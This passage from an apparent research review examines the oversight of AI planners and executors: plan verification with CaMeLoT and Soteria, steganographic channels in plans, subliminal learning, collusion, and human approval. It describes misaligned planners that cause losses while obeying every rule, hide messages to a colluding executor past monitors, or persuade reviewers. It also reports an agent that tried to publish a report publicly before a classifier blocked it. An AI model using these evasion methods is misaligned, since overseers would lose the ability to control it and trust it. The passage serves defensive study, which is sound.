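CaMeL's interpreter runs the program as written, so CaMeL does not have this gap between plan and execution. Checking the program in advance therefore covers every sequence of calls it can make. *CaMeLoT* adds such a check and can enforce a kind of rule that CaMeL's policies cannot.

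It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves it can make between them. At each point it records which tool the program is calling, which tools it has already called and which arguments may come from untrusted sources. The rules are written in temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold, must eventually happen or must not happen until something else has.

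The main example is an agent that handles alerts for a company's security team. It may isolate a computer from the network, but only after confirming that it has the right one. It must also deal with every incident ticket it opens. In simplified form, the rules are:

A[¬isolate U confirmed]

AG(open_ticket ⟹ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

A means "on every path", U "until", G "always" and F "eventually". The second rule therefore requires a plan to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. A policy that runs at each tool call can't enforce this, because the violation is a call that never happens. This matters for misalignment because a planner can do harm by leaving out a step as well as by adding one.

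A program called a model checker explores the map. If a rule can fail, the checker returns a path on which the rule fails. *CaMeLoT* describes this path to the planner, which tries again. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo.

The researchers made seven unsafe versions of a safe plan for the security agent. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL cannot enforce, so the result confirms that the method works as intended but does not measure how often such plans occur. *CaMeLoT* also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote in response to requests designed to produce them. In one request, a user short of time asked the agent to skip the approval step.

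*CaMeLoT* can fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools that change something. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during execution, such as who can read a file at that moment. The two systems made the same decision on 59 of the 75 AgentDojo tasks that remained after excluding 22 that failed under both. In the other 16, CaMeL alone blocked nine plans and *CaMeLoT* alone blocked seven.

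*CaMeLoT* blocks some safe plans because its map leaves out the contents of conditions. Suppose a plan requests approval if a computer is important, and later isolates the computer under the same condition. Every real run that isolates the computer has requested approval first. But the map treats the two conditions as if each could be true or false independently, so *CaMeLoT* blocks the plan because of an impossible path that skips the request and still isolates the computer.

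*CaMeLoT* can also extract requirements from the user's request, to catch plans that follow every rule but don't do what the user asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right actions for 85 of 97 tasks. The same model also wrote the plans in the tests, so if it were misaligned, it could leave the same step out of both the requirements and the plan.

### When the rules or the model of the world are wrong

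A verifier can prove that a plan follows a rule, but not that the rule expresses what people meant. Dantas and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck. In one test, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but any remaining mistake is hard to notice because the verifier reports no violation.

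Even rules that people have checked can be too loose. The English version of one of Soteria's airline rules sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule accepts either kind of disruption, so a $100 payment for a delay would pass.

Rules can also leave out a harm entirely. In one run, an unprotected agent upgraded a ticket to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. Soteria would have blocked this run because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But none of the 24 published rules seems to forbid upgrading the ticket, looking it up again, making that check and then cancelling.

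The description of the world may also be wrong. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as its contract states. If a result contradicts the contract, the monitor stops the run, but by then the tool has already acted. If the airline's database is a few hours out of date, the check for flown flights can return the wrong answer without violating its contract.

Scale is another limit. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, fewer than in the average CaMeL-NOVA plan for operating a computer.

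### A loss that breaks no rule

A misaligned planner could cause a loss while obeying rules like Soteria's. In an invented example, an airline's assistant can send compensation certificates. Before it sends one, the plan must look up the customer and the reservation, confirm that the flight was late or cancelled, and set the amount at $50 or $100 per passenger.

On a typical day, 400 eligible customers contact the assistant about delayed flights, with two passengers on each booking. The airline intends to pay $50 per passenger, once, to customers who complain. Forty of the 400 complain, so an honest planner sends 40 × $100 = $4,000.

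The misaligned planner learned in training to pursue high customer ratings. It sends every eligible customer three certificates at the higher rate, which comes to 400 × 3 × $200 = $240,000. A checker finds nothing wrong with any of the 400 plans, because the planner looks up every customer and flight as required and the rules allow every amount.

The airline then tightens the rules one at a time.

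| Rules in force | Sent per day | Excess over the honest $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | $240,000 | $236,000 |
| Delays pay only $50 per passenger | $120,000 | $116,000 |
| Also, one certificate per reservation | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Also, a total budget of $6,000 per day | $6,000 | $2,000 |

The first change only corrects a formula. The next two require a running count of certificates across many conversations. Each conversation has its own plan, so a checker that examines one plan at a time can't keep that count, and the tool that sends certificates would have to do it.

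The final excess of $2,000 also understates the possible damage. If the planner spends the whole budget on customers who didn't complain, all $6,000 goes to the wrong people and the 40 customers who should have received $4,000 get nothing. If *B* is the daily budget and nobody notices for *T* days, the misspent total can reach

*B* × *T*

or $180,000 over 30 days. The airline can reduce *B*, but not below what honest payments require, so a planner that can make those payments can also misdirect them.

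A rule requiring a customer complaint would stop most of this. But in a design like CaMeL, a reader model would decide whether a message is a complaint by answering a question that the planner wrote. The planner could word that question broadly, such as whether the customer "mentioned any inconvenience".

### Whether people can check plans that matter

An airline checking a plan can at least list the losses it fears. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that this kind of checking fails for the plans that matter most, because people can't verify beforehand that an AGI's output is safe if it is capable of bringing about a pivotal act. In his view, such a plan would work only because the AGI had discovered things about the world that people don't know, so they couldn't trace its effects. He compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could read it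 correctly but not see why cold air would come out, because they wouldn't know the physics.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

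People can also use a second model to help them check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. A person would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, the person can judge much more easily whether it is real.

Checking a plan can, however, be harder than writing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. A checker can avoid this difficulty by refusing any plan it can't analyse. Soteria handles loops this way by rejecting every plan that contains a cycle, and in its strict mode it runs only fully verified plans. The planner then has to find a plan that works and that the verifier can analyse, which shifts much of the work of checking to the planner.

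Machine-checked proofs are the best evidence for Christiano's side. A model can write a proof that is too long or strange for anyone to follow, and a small program can still confirm that every step is valid. People only need to understand the theorem and trust the checker. So people can check an output that depends on ideas they don't have, as long as someone can state exactly what it has to achieve.

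Nobody can fully check most plans in the physical or social world before they run. A theorem's statement contains everything that matters to whether a proof of it is correct, but a complete statement of "this drug will not hurt patients" would require a model of the human body that nobody has. The effects of a plan to change a law depend on how millions of people react, and the plan itself may change their reactions. People can still check parts of these plans, such as doses and budgets, but the harm may lie in the parts they cannot state.

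In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano considers solutions generally easy to check, and he suggests that changing this one assumption would bring his own views close to Christiano's. If checking is easy, people can safely hand difficult work to AI and reject bad results. Wentworth doubts that it is easy, partly because people buy many everyday products with faults they don't notice. A website can look fine to every visitor and still have a security hole, so even Wei's example covers only the properties that visitors can see.

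Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3 by how sensible they looked, then compared the ratings with the outcomes. The correlation was never higher than 0.18. Most plans received high ratings, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but a high rating was clearly not much evidence that a plan would work.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers verification an important safety method, but doubts that hand-written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers would then still have to deal with the risks of learned systems. Soteria and *CaMeLoT* fit this view, since each verifies the plan but not the model that wrote it.

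When people can't predict a plan's effects, they usually carry it out in stages and use the results of each stage to inform the next. A drug trial starts with a few volunteers and low doses, so that an unexpected harm shows up while it is still small. Staging works if the harm appears early, but a capable misaligned planner could choose a plan that causes harm only in its later stages.

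## Hidden messages in plans

A verifier like Soteria or *CaMeLoT* examines what a plan does and ignores details that don't affect its actions, such as the name of a variable or the order of two unrelated searches. A planner could use those details to send a message. This matters mostly in the fourth case, where a misaligned planner and a misaligned executor cooperate. The plan to pay Acme's invoice might pass every check and still contain a signal that only the executor recognizes. Hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary is called steganography. Unlike encryption, it conceals the existence of the message as well as its content.

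### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as the warden's agents carry them and can read everything, so the prisoners try to hide the escape plan in innocent-looking messages. In a split AI system, the planner and executor are the prisoners, and whatever checks the plan is the warden.

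Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Let C stand for ordinary messages and S for messages that carry something hidden, and let P_C(*x*) and P_S(*x*) be the probabilities of a particular message *x* in each case. The relative entropy between them is

D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(*x*) · log₂( P_C(*x*) / P_S(*x*) )

where the sum covers every possible message. This number is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. At zero there may still be a hidden message, but reading the text gives the warden no advantage over guessing.

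When the relative entropy ε is above zero, the warden has some evidence. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε), or 93% when ε is 0.1. Over 100 independent messages, the relative entropy adds up to 10, and this minimum falls to 2^(−10), about one in a thousand. If ε is zero, extra messages don't help the warden.

Calculating the measure requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. Cachin warned that a model of steganography is only as good as its description of real messages. Random bits hide a message perfectly if prisoners normally exchange random bits, but no warden would allow that. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, find the problem circular for the reasoning that language models write, because an auditor collecting ordinary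 samples must already know which ones hide nothing; the same is true of plans.

Anwar and colleagues therefore look at what the text enables its readers to do. They compare the suspected receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code:

gap = receiver's gain from the text − sentinel's gain from the text

Suppose a plan raises an executor's success on some programming tests from 40% to 80%, but raises the sentinel's only from 40% to 50%. The executor gains 30 percentage points more than the sentinel, which suggests that the plan contains something only the executor can use. This comparison can expose a message even when the relative entropy is zero. However, it can only detect messages that affect the task the auditor chose, so today's tests would miss a signal to misbehave next Thursday. A gap would also appear without a hidden message if the sentinel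 were simply less able than the executor.

### Who could read the message

Cachin's definition of steganography requires that the receiver can recover some of the hidden message, so a designer can also defeat steganography by removing the receiver. An interpreter like CaMeL's decodes only its own language. It makes the same tool calls whether the planner names a variable `invoice` or `bill`, so a message hidden in the name doesn't affect execution.

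A language-model executor might decode a message hidden in a name, because it reads names, comments and phrasing along with the instructions, and any of these can influence what it does next. Soteria's executor is a language model, although a monitor limits the calls it can make.

Some of the planner's text also passes beyond the interpreter to other receivers. In the Acme plan, the question "What is the total?" goes to the reader. The body of an email goes to its recipient, and in a team of agents each instruction goes to another planner. A later copy of the planner might find the plan in a log. The reader is the least worrying receiver, because the most it can do with a secret instruction is return a false value.

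Anwar and colleagues see early signs of steganographic ability in current models. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ greatly in how well they decode the same texts. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that probes of a model's internal activity can flag models trained to hide messages.

### How much a plan can hide

Suppose a plan contains *k* free choices, each among *m* options that work equally well. The planner can then write the plan in *m*^*k* different ways, and each version could stand for a different message. As Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, explains, a channel without noise carries log₂ *M* bits per use if the receiver can distinguish *M* outputs. The limit for the plan is therefore

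log₂(*m*^*k*) = *k* · log₂(*m*) bits

A plan with 40 choices among four options each can hold 40 × 2 = 80 bits, enough for ten characters of ordinary text. The average CaMeL-NOVA plan has 213 lines, and if each line offered one choice among four options, the plan could hold 426 bits. The order of steps can also carry information. Five steps that can run in any order have 120 possible sequences, which adds about 6.9 bits.

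To stay inconspicuous, a planner has to keep choosing options at its usual rates, so it can't use all of this capacity. Suppose it picks one of the four options 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The entropy of these choices, a measure of their unpredictability, is about 0.85 bits per choice. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for sources with a limited memory of what came before, the information in a perfectly hidden message can approach the entropy of the ordinary text, which is the maximum. In the example, that maximum is about 34 bits over 40 choices.

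To send the full 80 bits, the planner would have to use the four options equally often. A formula in Cachin's paper gives the price:

entropy of the usual choices + relative entropy to equal use = log₂(*m*)

Here the relative entropy is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits per choice, or 46 bits over the plan, which gives a warden who knows the planner's habits strong evidence of a hidden message. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same trade-off to groups of agents, which can make their hidden coordination harder to detect only by sending less information.

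### Narrowing the channel

A designer can also reduce the number of choices. Suppose 20 of the 40 choices concern names and layout, 8 concern the order of steps, and 12 concern the wording of instructions to another model. The table shows four measures applied in turn, with invented numbers.

| Measure | Choices left | Bits left | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 among 4 options | 80 | None |
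| Standard formatting: a program renames variables, deletes comments and sorts steps whose order doesn't matter | 12 among 4 | 24 | People lose names and comments that help them understand the plan |
| Typed fields: 8 instructions become choices between 2 permitted values | 8 among 2, and 4 among 4 | 16 | The planner can't ask for anything the designers did not foresee |
| Rewording: another model rewrites the other 4 instructions | 8 among 2 | 8 | The new wording may lose a detail |
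| Short plans: half as many steps | 4 among 2 | 4 | The plan has fewer fallbacks |

Standard formatting has the fewest drawbacks, because an ordinary program can do it without changing what the plan does. However, the program must correctly distinguish independent steps, which two searches usually are, from dependent ones, such as two edits to the same file.

Typed fields make it easier to calculate how much hidden information a plan can still carry. Metere considers a boundary that lets a model pass on only one of *D* permitted actions or a refusal, which limits each call to log₂(*D* + 1) bits. With seven permitted actions, the limit is three bits. Any arguments passed along with the action add more bits. A payment of up to $5,000, in whole cents, has 500,000 possible values and can carry about 19 bits, unless a rule requires it to match the invoice. The same kind of calculation supports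 both FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers and proposals to limit oracles to very short answers.

Rewording is an old defence against hidden messages. During the Second World War, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased. The change had evidently destroyed a code word, but the receiver noticed and asked for the message again. An executor that can question the planner could do the same. Rewording also preserves any message that depends on meaning, such as which of two suitable suppliers the plan contacts first. The model that rewords the text must be independent of the planner, or it could pass the message on in its own wording.

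Shortening plans makes them more likely to fail when the planner can't see what happens. Without its fallbacks, a CaMeL-NOVA plan would fail whenever the screen looked different from what the planner expected.

Even a rigid format leaves other ways to send hidden messages. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the time between calls, the length of an output and the choice of whether to make a call. The design groups requests into fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes, which adds delay and extra data. According to the paper, these measures reduce hidden channels but do not eliminate them.

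### When one bit is enough

Four bits can still distinguish 16 messages, and sometimes one bit is enough to do serious harm. The argument goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who in 1973 asked how to stop a program from leaking the private data it works on. In his example, a customer gives data to a service program, which sends a bill to both the customer and the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the amount of the bill. Lampson suspected that preventing every such leak would often be impossible, and advised designers to limit how much information the remaining channels can carry as far as they can while keeping the program useful.

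Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this advice limits how much information leaks but may not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one fragment of a customer's record rather than another, but a capable agent limited to one bit can use it to reveal the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis. A planner and executor that already share a harmful aim might need only a signal to act now.

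According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of the following is true:

- The sender does not choose what to leak strategically.
- The two sides lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small for even the most harmful fact.

Reducing capacity therefore works well against the theft of a large database, where the harm grows with the number of records, but poorly against a signal to act. The argument is theoretical and describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that current models would find such a signal. The argument is still a good reason to restrict what the executor can do as well as what the planner can tell it. In the earlier airline example, a budget of $6,000 a day would limit the loss from improper certificates no matter how many secret messages the planner sent.

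### Models with a shared origin

A planner and executor made from the same model may interpret each other's outputs more easily. They share associations that a model from another company may lack, so one might pick up a hint in the other's output without any earlier agreement. There is also evidence that models with a shared origin can pass on traits during training.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on those numbers. The data never mentions cats, but the student sometimes develops a preference for them too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes the original result as requiring that the teacher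 and student share a base model, the network from which developers make specialized versions.

Subliminal learning requires no intention to send a message, and it happens only when the student trains on the teacher's output. An executor that only reads a plan does not acquire the planner's aims this way. But if a developer trains an executor on thousands of successful plans from a misaligned planner, the executor could become misaligned too, which would turn the second case, with an obedient executor, into the fourth. Removing suspicious content from the plans might not prevent this, since students in the experiments picked up the teacher's traits even from filtered numbers.

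*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift. Other models represent ideas differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same shift in them. When the researchers gave the model OLMo its own version of a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written with that trait.

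A shared base model now looks less essential to subliminal learning than it did in 2025. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on a teacher's filtered numbers and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison model did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs met this standard, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of runs met it. The median gain among those was only 0.8 points, but a few gains were large, the highest being 61.1 points.

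A shared origin mattered even less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage in the main comparison. Developers increasingly use this kind of training. The experiments mostly tested small models and fondness for animals, so they don't establish that a harmful aim would spread as easily. Using different base models for the planner and executor is a sensible precaution, but it would be safer to also avoid training one on the other's output.

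### Whether separate systems would collude

Drexler's case for open agencies depends on the claim that collusion among diverse systems is fragile. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives the conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The table lists these conditions and shows how they apply to one planner and one model executor.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | One planner and one executor |
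|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails if anyone refuses | It usually needs both |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Often copies of one model |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | The plan is a channel |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little visible | Depends on what returns to the planner |
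| Everyone knows the situation | They lack this shared knowledge | Depends on their training and prompts |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. Competing planners produce better proposals, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models that treat each problem separately give more stable results. If each of 20 critics independently had a 10% chance of exposing a deception, it would go unexposed only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the critics were 20 copies that always behaved alike, it would go unexposed 90% of the time.

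Yudkowsky objected that 20 systems much smarter than people would notice if they could all do better by cooperating. Each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't join this arrangement because they can't predict such systems well enough. Even two systems with different goals may prefer sharing control to letting people switch them both off. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate but, like Soares, doubted that they could do enough to matter. He also thought that training systems to detect one another's deceptions would teach them to think about deception.

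Drexler answered that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general claims about smart entities don't provide one. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. This is logically correct, but a developer also needs a way to recognize an arrangement that works. A commenter raised the case of copies of one model, which may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that designers should often treat copies as a single source of information. He suggested denying them a shared clock, to make it harder to coordinate their timing, and rerunning them from saved points to see how they behave under different conditions.

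Dalrymple found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two systems that interact without constraints. He expected the probability of collusion between them to approach 1 as the systems became more capable. In his own architecture, AI systems would supply clever guesses to algorithms that produce correct results even if the guesses are bad. A dishonest guess could slow such an algorithm but not make its result wrong, so two colluding systems could achieve very little.

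## The person between plan and action

A planner needs no hidden code to influence a person, because people act on plain text. Many designs rely on people all the same. A person carries out every step that a tool AI recommends, and CaMeL can ask the user when a tool call fails its policy. A harmful step can get past this person in three ways, as the Acme invoice illustrates:

- The person reads a false but convincing explanation, such as that Acme has changed banks, and pays the wrong account in good faith.
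- The person approves the payment without looking at the account number.
- The person copies the account number from one system into another, which treats it as the user's own instruction.

A measure against one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a longer explanation gives a careful reader more to check, but it also gives the planner more opportunity to persuade them.

### Persuasion against experts

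*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments with 6,923 people. Three experiments measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further each type of persuader moved opinion than a chat about a neutral topic did.

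| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their place.

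The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

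Limiting the length of a planner's explanations would therefore probably reduce the planner's influence. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as coached champions, and a short explanation leaves out details a reviewer might need.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that the result may not carry over to real donations, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound.

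Most of the influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. The fading matters a good deal for elections but is less reassuring about plans, because a clerk only has to believe an explanation until the payment goes out.

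### Covert argument and requested advice

A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla), found a much smaller effect when the AI hid its purpose. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

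| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. The covert chatbot could attempt persuasion only after users raised the topic, so the small effect may reflect limited exposure as well as weak persuasion.

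Someone who uses an advice-only system starts the conversation by asking what to do, which is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. The experiment therefore does not show that such a system would have little influence over the plan it recommends. It is more reassuring about a slower danger, that a system people use for other things might gradually change their opinions. Even then, it tested a policy on which people already had a view, so the result may not apply to someone with no earlier view to defend, such as a clerk choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers.

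Advice can also change what people do without changing much of what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom were given up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. Most of them asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But they left people's uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so a study that measured only these would have missed the effect.

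Instructions to be accurate can limit the harm when someone misuses a sound model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory substantially, as well as lower it, and people reported more trust in AI after a model argued for the theory than after one argued against it. A prompt to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, but a misaligned planner might disregard such a prompt. Later corrections, which do not depend on the planner's cooperation, reversed the false beliefs. This supports Drexler's idea of giving people independent critics as well as a plan.

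There is little evidence of such powerful persuasion outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds none, and Linch guesses that current systems are somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive skill. One exception is a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, and some used false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The general lack of evidence is also less informative about advisers than about political campaigns, because a campaign has to win people's attention and an adviser already has its user's.

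### Following wrong advice

People often accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency known as automation bias. It is hard to study because accepting advice is sensible when the advice is good. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

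In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI, and 3% when they could ask for AI advice. Another experiment recorded participants' confidence and offered some of them 10 cents for each correct answer, with a 10-cent penalty for each wrong one.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10% | 75.9 |
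| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 17% | 73.5 |

Paying people made them ask the AI slightly less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without AI. The advice had this effect even when people didn't ask for it. When it appeared automatically, they declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Film trivia is an artificial test, and most people have learned that AI usually answers factual questions correctly. But a reviewer of plans needs to be willing to say "I don't know." A clerk who can't tell whether an account number is right should stop the payment, and a confident recommendation makes the clerk less likely to do so.

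*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience which systems to trust. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one.

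When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. A person who approves plans often gets no such feedback, because the damage from a bad plan may appear months later or never be discovered.

Feedback can also build trust that a misaligned planner could exploit. In one experiment, some assistants gave correct advice in four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. They persuaded people more often than chance would predict. Only 24 participants faced this combination, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a good record on routine plans offers little protection against a planner that behaves differently when more is at stake.

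More detailed explanations do not reliably help either. In the preregistered experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. With richer explanations, people followed correct advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, but they rejected wrong advice only 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at telling whether it was right. This is a problem for Karnofsky's tool AI, whose summary is meant to help users decide whether to act.

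### Approval without reading

Persuasion matters only if the person reads the explanation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. However, many users no longer wanted the requests. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

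Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

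| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a system had required approval from both the testers and the classifier, the testers would have caught only six dangerous commands beyond the classifier's 937. The testers also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A planner that saved a harmful command for late in a long session would therefore be more likely to get it approved.

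The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may underestimate how careful real users are. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to replace the approval requests. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may also have differed in their users or tasks.

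Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after clicking "approve" too many times. One remedy is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do, but developers have to configure it for each new ability. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a preview of another remedy, a classifier that judges each action in place of the user. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

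This mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. In one case inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. No attacker was involved, so separating untrusted text from the planner would not have helped.

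The change replaces a person with a model as the check on the planner's actions. This seems to be a clear improvement for obviously dangerous commands. It is less certain to help when a misaligned planner chooses harmful steps that look ordinary, especially if the planner and the classifier share faults from similar training. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

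People may review whole plans better than single actions. When the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have mostly wanted something different rather than spotted a danger, but such a high rate suggests that they were reading the plans. Asking for approval once, before a complete plan runs, may therefore get more attention than asking at every step. Since agents often depart from their plans, this approval is most useful when something like CaMeL's interpreter enforces the plan.

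### Text and access that people carry

A person can also connect two systems that the software keeps apart. In Willison's example, a user who is promised a monkey picture moves private data out of the system.

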